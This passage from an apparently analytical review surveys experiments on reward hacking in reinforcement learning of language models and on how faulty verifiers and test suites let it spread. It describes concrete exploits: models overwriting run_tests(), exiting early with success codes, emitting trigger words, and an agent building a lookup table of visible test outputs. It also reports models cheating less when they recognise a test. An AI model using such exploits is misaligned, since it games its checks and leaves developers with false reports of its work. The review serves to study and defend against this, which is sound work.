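Wu and Tang suggest that the second phase helped the models understand what kind of output would pass. But the sequence could also arise because training reinforces whatever passes. Overwriting with assertions usually fails, so it becomes less common, while overwriting with print statements always passes, so it becomes more common even if it is very rare at first. The temporary retreat may just be the period after the first behaviour has declined and before the second has become common.

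Wu and Tang hypothesized that the exploit returned because honest attempts earned too little reward. They first tested this by replacing the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then continued to solve problems honestly and never entered the third phase, but Llama, which solved fewer of the easier problems, still entered it.

A second test limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Each step used 256 rollouts, and the limit was 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 correct ones. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest phase and made the exploit take over sooner. This is stronger evidence than the change in difficulty because the limit does not make the problems any harder. It only caps how many honest successes training reinforces, which leaves the exploit with less competition. The result agrees with Liu's model, in which a reliable exploit spreads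 faster when honest attempts fail more often.

The next table compares models trained with and without the ability to overwrite the tests. Wu and Tang measured hacking on LeetCode problems with overwriting allowed, and the other scores with overwriting blocked.

| Model | Overwriting allowed in training | Hacking rate | LeetCode pass@1 | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |
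| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |

On LeetCode, Phi-4-mini lost more than nine-tenths of its honest performance, but it may still have been able to program. A model with a strong habit of overwriting the tests may write little else on a familiar kind of problem, so its response fails when overwriting no longer works. Performance fell less on HumanEval, which suggests that the model kept much of its underlying ability, although HumanEval problems are also easier.

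Wu and Tang found similar behaviour in two newer models that had already undergone reinforcement learning. Without a remedy, Qwen3-4B ended up hacking 79.0 percent of the time and Qwen3-8B 75.2 percent. Their LeetCode scores were 11.5 and 14.0 percent, compared with 20.1 and 24.5 percent under a penalty based on the models' internal activity.

### Models that barely learned to hack

Other researchers have tried without success to make a rare exploit take over. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed called djinn, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier provides the true reward. The easiest exploit requires only a particular string in a comment. A harder one requires the program to alter the inputs that the verifier uses to calculate the expected outputs. Each problem description contains a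 hint disguised as a specification, log or error message. A model could in principle work out the exploit from this hint.

EleutherAI trained mainly Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. It varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs let the model try again after feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. The gap overstated hacking, because many of the supposed hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier's tests missed.

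Qwen3-8B resisted hacking here but hacked 75 percent of the time in Wu and Tang's experiment. One likely reason is the number of exploits. In Wu and Tang's environment, overwriting run_tests() worked on every problem, so each success made the same behaviour more likely on all of them. If the 26 types of exploit in djinn were equally common, each would work on only about 4 percent of problems. A policy that used one of them indiscriminately would usually fail, and honest attempts would earn more reward. To hack most of the problems, the policy would have to learn many separate exploits or a general habit of looking for them.

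Qwen3 models seemed slow to develop that general habit. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 of 26 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35 percent of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still hacked about 25 percent of the time, but Qwen3-32B did so less than 5 percent of the time.

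*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Golechha, Black and Bloom, points to a different pattern of resistance. They used DAPO to train two GPT-OSS models and two open Olmo 3 models on difficult competitive programming problems with three loopholes. One loophole let a program exit before the tests had run, with a code that signals success.

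In one version, the prompt included a description of the hacks and an instruction not to use them. The researchers tried three strengths of KL penalty, and all four models learned to hack under most of them. In another version, the prompt did not mention the hacks. The models had instead learned about them through fine-tuning on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

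GPT-OSS was therefore the more susceptible family in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment and the more resistant one here. This may be because EleutherAI trained the models to imitate examples of hacking, while the documents used by Golechha and colleagues only described it. Those documents taught the models about the hacks but mostly did not make them more likely to hack before reinforcement learning began. A policy trained on descriptions of an exploit can still use it so rarely that reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce.

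The changes Golechha and colleagues made to increase hacking fit this explanation. For the models that had learned from documents, they increased the group size and relaxed the upper clipping limit. A larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit, and a looser limit lets the exploit's probability grow more in one update. They also switched to harder problems, which made hacking more consistent, especially in the more capable models.

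A takeover can be temporary. One of the larger Olmo models learned to hack and then stopped later in the same run.

The successful experiments all used GRPO or DAPO. They show that group-relative training can turn a rare exploit into the dominant behaviour, but they do not compare it with an algorithm such as PPO. Other kinds of reinforcement learning also reward errors that the grader accepts, so it is unclear how much faster or more often group-relative scoring makes an exploit spread.

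### Production-scale evidence

Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production RL also started with a model that hacked less than 1 percent of the time. Anthropic had taught the model about several hacks through synthetic documents, and it learned to hack when trained in vulnerable coding environments from the development of Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Golechha and colleagues point out that Anthropic has not published the details of its training methods and environments, so outsiders cannot attribute this result to group-relative scoring. Some newer models cheat much less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives average cheating rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the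 rate was 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5. Low rates may partly reflect an ability to recognize tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in one environment, but in only 7 percent when the prompt described it as part of a benchmark. Gray Swan's results cannot isolate the effect of group-relative updates either, because it tests finished models, whose behaviour reflects every stage of training and any safeguards added by the developers.

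## Experiments with faulty tests and answer checkers

The exploits that became dominant in the coding environments relied on a deliberately planted loophole that worked on every task. Many verifier mistakes, such as a missed edge case, are harder for a policy to exploit. Researchers have studied which mistakes matter by keeping the tasks fixed and changing only the verifier.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

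In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers always knew the true reward. They deliberately added specific errors to the verifier that supplied the training reward.

The main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which got about one answer in five right before training. Each run lasted up to 500 steps of DAPO, with 256 rollouts per step in groups of four. The table gives each model's pass@1 on 500 new problems after training, graded without the planted mistakes.

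| Verifier's mistake during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
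| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points. Accepting any response that contained "python" destroyed its performance, even though few wrong answers passed under this rule at the start of training.

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, while models rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and then made up its output. For the sum above, one of the "python" models gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

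Training on "Certainly" still did harm. Once nearly every response contains the word, all the responses in nearly every group pass, and the policy stops improving at arithmetic, though it keeps much of its ability. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0 percent of problems, almost the same as the model trained with a correct verifier, which solved 91.0 percent. The model trained on "python" solved only 4.0 percent, compared with 86.2 percent before training.

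Accepting approximate answers had a similar effect to "Certainly". By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly all wrong answers, because the policy had learned to give answers close to the correct one. Egashira and colleagues then accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, and the verifier made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided rule may teach a policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

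Wrongly rejecting correct answers was usually less harmful, even when it happened almost all the time. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response that a language detector classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that fooled the detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiments with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Each time, "Python" led to collapse and "Certainly" led to a plateau.

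### Random errors mostly slow learning

In Rad and colleagues' model, moderate random errors slow training but don't change its eventual result. But real training runs have a fixed length, so a delay can still lower the final score. OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and a clean verifier averaged 48.4 percent on six benchmarks. The average fell to 47.8 percent when the verifier rejected 10 percent of correct answers, and to 46.8 percent when it accepted 10 percent of incorrect ones.

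Some models tolerate much more reward noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues trained models with PPO and reversed the rewards on a fixed share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent, although Rad and colleagues' model predicts only slower learning at that level.

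The weight given to rare passes may also matter. Budianu and Bejar's Stanford student project, *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, studied an algorithm that gives a lone pass in a group of 16 an advantage of 15, compared with 3.9 under GRPO. If the policy never solves a problem and the verifier flips 10 percent of its verdicts, about 81 percent of such groups contain at least one false pass. In their experiment, this noise cut pass@1 from 51 to 30 percent, but pass@32 only from 78 to 74 percent. The result is preliminary because they trained a half-billion-parameter model only once per setting. They also did not run GRPO with the same noise, so the experiment does not show how much of the damage came from the larger weight.

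### Predicting which triggers spread

Egashira and colleagues propose that a trigger's effect depends on how common the trigger is before training and on whether responses containing it tend to be correct. They measure the second property with the conditional advantage, C(t), which is the average advantage that responses containing trigger t would receive from a perfect verifier.

For example, suppose a group of four contains one correct response and three wrong ones. A perfect verifier would give the correct response an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct response and one wrong response, then

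C(t) = (1.73 − 0.58)/2 ≈ +0.58

If it appears only in two wrong responses, C(t) is −0.58. The trigger's frequency is 50 percent in both cases.

To test the idea, Egashira and colleagues sampled 10,240 responses from OLMo before training and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of them. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any response containing that phrase. The table shows four of the results. With a correct verifier, the true reward reaches about 0.9.

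| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread alongside correct arithmetic and led to a plateau. "Reason step by" led to collapse, because the model began repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model learned to solve the problems without it.

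Gupta and Joshi conclude that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the trigger's conditional advantage and its initial frequency. This product is the total advantage a perfect verifier would give to responses with the trigger, divided by the number of all responses. Its sign roughly indicates whether correct training would make the trigger more or less common. But the four outcomes do not follow the order of the products. A value of −0.008 went with the best result and −0.017 with the worst, while both positive values fell in between. Egashira and colleagues treat frequency and conditional advantage as separate factors, which fits these examples better.

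The result for "Let me verify" also conflicts with the simplest models of competing strategies, which predict that a behaviour that always passes will gain on one that sometimes fails. Negative leakage could explain this if the phrase shared parameters with unsuccessful ways of solving the problem. Honest attempts also improved quickly, which left the phrase with little advantage.

Rapid improvement in honest problem-solving may also explain why rare triggers can die out in arithmetic, even though overwriting run_tests() took over in LeetCode training from a starting rate of about 0.1 percent. In both settings, the policy initially solved about a fifth of its problems. That share could rise to about 90 percent in arithmetic, but the LeetCode problems were hard enough that honest attempts probably kept failing for much longer.

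Genuine solutions compete more easily with a trigger that works only some of the time. When "python" caused a false pass 80 percent of the time instead of 100, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen model got worse at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was almost as good as with a correct verifier.

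Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50 percent to a low conditional advantage. However, Egashira and colleagues calculate that advantage with a perfect verifier, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty verifier gives a reward. The pass rates offer a simpler explanation. Made-up code output is almost always wrong, so it passes about half the time, while honest arithmetic can eventually pass more than 85 percent of the time. An exploit that passes 80 percent of the time keeps a higher pass rate than honest arithmetic for longer, which would explain the late recovery.

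The trigger had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training.

Conditional advantage helps explain these results, but it is of limited use for forecasting. Calculating it requires a trusted verifier. The tests of three-word phrases used one model, one run per phrase and a narrow range of starting frequencies, so they do not show what happens to a trigger that appears in one response in a thousand.

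### Training on a leaky test suite

Egashira and colleagues chose the errors they studied, while Zhang used the errors already present in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. MBPP+, an extended version, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on the extra tests, using the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computation.

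Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 GRPO steps for each set of tests. Zhang then repeated it with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Every run trained on the same 250 tasks. The held-out evaluation used 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval tasks, and Zhang always graded the answers with the extra tests.

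Models trained on the extra tests did not also have to pass the original ones. This made little difference, because only 1.4 percent of the rollouts that earned a reward from the extra tests failed the originals.

The original tests made training look more successful than it was. In the Qwen runs that used them, 58.8 percent of rollouts earned a reward. This total includes the 50.0 percent that also passed the extra tests and the 8.8 percent that failed them, called disputed passes. In the runs that used the extra tests, 50.4 percent of rollouts earned a reward. The original tests therefore inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, almost entirely because of disputed passes.

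On the held-out tasks, the models trained on the extra tests were 0.20 points ahead. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a gap below 1.5 points, and the upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points.

This is reassuring, but training had only a small effect. Both groups of models improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval. A gap of 0.75 points would be between a quarter and a half of those gains. The experiment therefore rules out a large absolute loss, but not the loss of a substantial fraction of the improvement from training.

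The average might also hide damage on particular kinds of task. Zhang looked separately at 47 held-out tasks whose original tests had accepted disputed programs from the untrained model. On these, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests were 1.6 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on the other MBPP tasks. However, five tasks accounted for 60 percent of the gap, and for DeepSeek-Coder the difference went the other way. Zhang had not planned this comparison and treats it as exploratory.

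### How many of the accepted programs were wrong

Some of the extra tests use invalid inputs, require an unstated convention or reject correct code. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 disputed passes from the Qwen runs, using written rules that a person had checked task by task.

About 48 percent of the disputed passes contained genuinely wrong code, with a confidence interval of 36 to 61 percent. Disputed passes made up about 15 percent of all passes, so the estimated hacked share is about 7 percent. The estimate of wrong code started at 69 percent and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. A developer who trusted those tests completely would have overestimated the hacked share by a factor of two.

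Before training, Zhang also ran an audit to predict where disputed passes would occur. For each task, the untrained model wrote 16 programs. The task's leakiness was the fraction of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. The audit needs a second set of tests but no training.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its disputed passes in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
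| Disputed share of passes on leaky tasks, minus the share on other tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Share of disputed passes with genuinely wrong code | 48% | 45% | 63% |

In the Qwen runs, disputed passes made up 45.9 percent of passes on the tasks the audit marked as leaky and 2.1 percent on the rest. About half of the disputed passes came from 18 of the 250 tasks. The Llama estimate of wrong code is less reliable because Zhang examined those programs less thoroughly.

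Auditing 16 samples per task cannot prove that a test suite is sound. Training later produced disputed passes on 74 tasks where the audit had found none. The audit is weakest on hard tasks, because only samples that pass the original tests can reveal a leak, and hard tasks produce few of them. On three tasks with no measured leak, most of the later passes were disputed. The untrained model had passed each of these tasks at most four times in 16 attempts.

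### Why the errors did not grow

In 11.9 percent of the Qwen groups with at least one pass, every pass was disputed, so only disputed programs received a positive advantage. Even so, the disputed share of passes was 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

Zhang also trained DeepSeek-Coder and Llama for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek-Coder result is fairly strong, but the Llama runs were less informative because they had about a 63 percent chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

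After training, the models seem to have kept making mistakes they made before it. Zhang examined 11 cases in which wrong programs for a task repeatedly gave the same kind of wrong output. In nine of them, that output was at least as common in the untrained models' disputed passes as in the trained models'. In the largest case, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a search of the disputed passes found no sign of deliberate attempts to fool the tests.

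These bugs were specific to single tasks, whereas "Certainly" and "python" worked on every sum.

The length of Zhang's runs made this difference larger. The reported counts imply about 6,400 rollouts per 400-step run, or 800 groups of eight. With 250 tasks, each task came up only about three times. Suppose a policy uses a general exploit in 10 percent of its attempts on every task, and makes a particular bug in 10 percent of its attempts on one task. Even if neither becomes more common, a run would reward the exploit about 640 times and the bug two or three times.

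Egashira and colleagues used up to 128,000 rollouts per run, 20 times as many as Zhang's study. The contrast between the two studies therefore reflects the amount of training as well as the type of error. If Zhang's models had practised the same leaky tasks hundreds of times, they might have learned the wrong program for each one. Zhang's study shows that exploits of scattered bugs did not spread in short runs with small models, but it did not test longer training or larger models.

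### Weak tests on larger software tasks

Weak tests can reduce performance even if no single exploit becomes dominant. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to fix reported problems in real software repositories. They found 5,351 tasks whose tests accepted a plausible but wrong fix, and strengthened the tests for most of them. They then trained one model with the original tests and another with the stronger tests, on the same 4,889 tasks.

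The model trained on the stronger tests did better on held-out tasks at every step compared. It solved 59.1 percent after 200 steps, while the model trained on the original tests never exceeded 55.5 percent in its first 350 steps. But the model trained on the stronger tests looked worse on its training tasks. By step 250, it had solved 29.0 percent of them in all eight attempts, compared with 40.9 percent for the other model.

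Several things could explain why weak tests did more harm here than in Zhang's study. All 4,889 original test suites accepted a known kind of wrong fix, whereas the static audit found leaks in fewer than a third of Zhang's training tasks. Training also had a much larger effect here. Although a particular wrong fix is useful on only one task, a policy might learn a more general habit, such as stopping as soon as the reported symptom disappears.

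The training procedure may have added to the harm. Liu and colleagues permanently removed a task once all eight attempts had passed. With weak tests, this could remove a task that the policy had never correctly solved. Their comparison does not separate this effect from the reinforcement of wrong fixes, and they ran most comparisons only once.

The same project also had a checking error, this one affecting every task. The software that read the model's commands silently repaired some malformed ones, so rollouts containing them could still earn a reward. In a test on 160 tasks, one run reached a success rate of about 75 percent, then began to collapse after 42 passes through the data, with formatting problems. A run with an added check for formatting errors in the model's original text did not collapse. So a small error that training can reinforce on every task may take a long time to cause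 visible damage.

### How far the pattern holds

Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies supports distinguishing three kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. False passes that a policy can learn to trigger often lead to a plateau or collapse. Consistent errors that a policy cannot trigger at will tend to have limited effects or reduce accuracy gradually.

Exploits have also appeared outside arithmetic, with language models acting as verifiers. One judge tended to accept responses that opened like reasoning, and after a policy was trained against it, 94 percent of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

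Errors confined to particular questions can still do harm. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the answer key with wrong answers that the model had produced. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Although no general trigger was available, the verifier rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make and rejected the correct answers. Zhang's original tests usually still accepted correct programs, which may be why they did less harm.

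The distinction is also of limited use for prediction, because a developer often cannot know whether a policy will find and repeat a trigger until training is under way, and the answer can differ between models. Even a fairly common trigger that always passes may not spread, as the "let me verify" example shows.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few used models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Several important results rest on a single run or a single pair of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found no training studies of verifier errors in long tasks where a model uses tools. The *Arctic-SWE* comparison partly fills that gap, but it also used a Qwen model.

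## Held-out and stronger tests as extra information

A second set of tests gives a developer information that the training record lacks. Suppose ten rollouts pass the original tests, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label them correct or wrong. If every correct program must pass the new tests, and four of the ten fail them, only 2⁶ = 64 labellings remain. The developer now knows that four of the accepted programs are wrong but still cannot tell whether any of the other six are. But if a new test is defective, a correct program might fail it, so the developer could not conclude that all four are wrong.

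### Missing coverage and tampering

Tests can accept a wrong program because they miss the inputs on which it fails, or because the program has interfered with the testing. These problems need different remedies, and *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) treats them separately, calling the first specification adequacy and the second verifier integrity.

Hardcoding exploits gaps in test coverage. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests and kept other tests hidden. For the C compiler task, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up each program in the table, and it passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler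 that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

More tests do not help against a program that overwrites run_tests(), because the replacement function reports success without running them. The remedy is to run the original tests in a process that the submission cannot change. The need for this isolation predates language models. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe an early system for repairing the PHP interpreter in which the patched interpreter helped judge its own tests.

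An isolated verifier does not have to be secret. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lets an attacking model read the verifier's code but not edit it. Well-protected verifiers can withstand many attacks. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, agents tried to game the verifier on at least 15 of 20 audited tasks, but no exploit earned a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of tool-using agents in which hardening the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing task success. But isolation does not make the tests cover more cases, so the lookup table would still pass the same visible tests in a sealed environment.

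### How many tests are enough

Suppose a wrong program gives the right output on a fraction r of inputs, and each test uses an input drawn independently from the same distribution. The program then passes all n tests with probability rⁿ.

| Share of inputs the program gets right | Chance of passing 3 tests | Chance of passing 100 tests | Tests needed to catch it 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
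| 90% | 73% | 0.003% | 44 |
| 99% | 97% | 37% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% | 4,603 |

A hundred tests almost always catch the first program but miss the second more than a third of the time.

Weak tests are a particular problem when genuine solutions are rare, because nearly correct programs may be much more common. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, and in another 10 percent writes a program that is right on 99 percent of inputs. If all other attempts fail, the hacked share of passing attempts is 91 percent with three tests and 79 percent with a hundred. If the nearly correct programs are right on only 90 percent of inputs, the hacked share is 88 percent with three tests and 0.03 percent with a hundred.

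*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) measured a large improvement of this kind on competitive programming problems. On harder problems, only 17.8 percent of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed an older test collection were correct, compared with 55.9 percent of those that passed stronger tests. The hacked share, meaning the passing programs that were incorrect, therefore fell from about 82 to 44 percent, which is still high.

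### Why real tests are not independent

The calculation assumes that every test is drawn independently from all the inputs that matter, but the tests in a suite tend to resemble one another. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the Django web framework that required code to convert database passwords to text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. One test with a number as the password would have rejected all 25 patches, which would still have passed a hundred more tests with text passwords.

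Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, use an approximate formula for this overlap. If ρ is the average correlation between different tests' chances of catching an error, then n tests are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred tests are worth about nine independent tests, and no number of tests is worth more than ten. A program with a 10 percent chance of failing each test would then survive a hundred tests 38 percent of the time instead of 0.003 percent, and would survive any number of tests about 35 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues saw this kind of levelling off when they added randomly generated tests to competition problems.

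Tests written by a language model can miss the same cases that model-written programs mishandle. When Ma and colleagues had models write both the programs and the tests, the programs scored substantially higher on the models' tests than on the official ones.

Holding out a random part of an existing suite has a similar weakness, because the held-out part usually has the same gaps as the rest. *EvilGenie* held out 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten. In three cases, Claude Code wrote a heuristic program that did not solve the general problem but passed both the visible and held-out tests, because the whole suite covered the inputs poorly.

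### Tests kept out of the reward

Held-out tests let the developer compare the proxy reward with a better estimate of true performance, and stop the run or repair the verifier if the two diverge. They do not change the GRPO update. If the only passing rollout in a group of eight fails a held-out test, its advantage is still +2.65.

*SpecBench* measures this gap. Its visible tests check features one at a time, while its hidden tests combine them, as the written specification requires. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. The gap tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The agents were revising code, and their underlying models were not being trained, but this process, like training, selected for passing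 the visible tests.

A gap between visible and held-out test results does not always mean that a policy has found an exploit. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate. A small gap also does not rule out a large hacked share. Suppose 20 percent of the programs that pass the visible tests fail the held-out ones. If the held-out tests catch only half of the incorrect programs among them and never reject correct ones, the hacked share is 40 percent.

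Held-out tests also become less independent as developers use them to make decisions. Choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out score favours checkpoints that exploit gaps in those tests. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about tests that guide patch revision. They describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which models revised patches using generated tests, while the benchmark's own tests stayed hidden.

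| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before revision | After | GPT-4o, before revision | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches passing the generated tests | 229 | 251 | 176 | 198 |
| Of these, failing the hidden tests | 50 | 64 | 58 | 71 |
| Passing both | 179 | 187 | 118 | 127 |

After revision, each model had 22 more patches that passed the generated tests. Patches that failed the hidden tests accounted for 14 of that increase for one model and 13 for the other. The rest came from patches that passed both sets of tests.

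### Tests added to the reward

Adding stronger tests to the reward changes the update. Suppose two solutions in a group of eight pass, but one of them is wrong. A new test that rejects the wrong solution raises the genuine solution's advantage from +1.73 to +2.65 and lowers the wrong one's from +1.73 to −0.38.

When a developer adds new tests to the reward, they become part of the verifier, and the policy can learn to exploit whatever they miss. The impossibility results of Moya and colleagues apply to the enlarged suite as they did to the original. If the added tests were previously held out, the developer also needs new held-out tests to measure the remaining gap.

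*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates the search for these weaknesses. One model attacks the verifier, a second patches the hole, and a third checks that an honest solution can still pass. Each patch pushes the attacker towards new exploits. The process ends when the attacker fails or the budget runs out, so a stronger attacker, or a policy after thousands of rollouts, might still find another exploit.

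Stronger tests do not guarantee better programs. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the SQL task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks feedback, and can hurt when the work is too hard. In Zhang's training runs, stronger MBPP tests barely changed held-out accuracy.

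### Isomorphic perturbation testing

A single well-chosen test can sometimes reject a whole class of exploits. In the train puzzle, the renaming check from Helff and colleagues rejects any answer that merely lists each train's direction, however long the list. Adding more trains to the prompt would not stop this exploit, since the policy could list the new ones too.

Their full method, isomorphic perturbation testing, checks the same answer twice. The extensional check uses the original puzzle, and the isomorphic check uses a copy with new names for the trains and cars. An answer that passes the extensional check but fails the isomorphic one counts as a shortcut. The method needs only the model's answer, so it also works on models whose reasoning and parameters are private.

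Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model's answer passed the isomorphic check.

| Model | Solved in the hardest tier | Shortcuts in the hardest tier (of 250) | Shortcuts overall (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
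| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral 3 models | 1–7% | 0 | 0 |

Some shortcuts were plain lists, while others looked like rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it contains any of several named cars, a rule that fails once the names change.

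Helff and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models without RLVR took the shortcut, but neither did two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The comparison between Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B is more informative. Olmo 3 32B took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had a longer period of RLVR under the same setup, took 13.

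Controlled training gives better evidence of causation. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the extensional check and the other by the isomorphic check. They measured both rewards, which had a maximum of 10, throughout each run.

With the extensional check, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The extensional reward then kept rising while the isomorphic reward levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. With the isomorphic check, the gap stayed near zero. The comparison used one run per check on one kind of puzzle, but the difference was large and only the check changed.

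The isomorphic check can still miss other exploits. A policy could describe each eastbound train by its full set of attributes and join the descriptions with "or". This rule also just lists the trains, but it would still pass after the renaming as long as no westbound train had the same attributes as an eastbound one. Measuring the gap between the two checks would not reveal this exploit, because the answer passes both.

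### Wrong patches on software benchmarks

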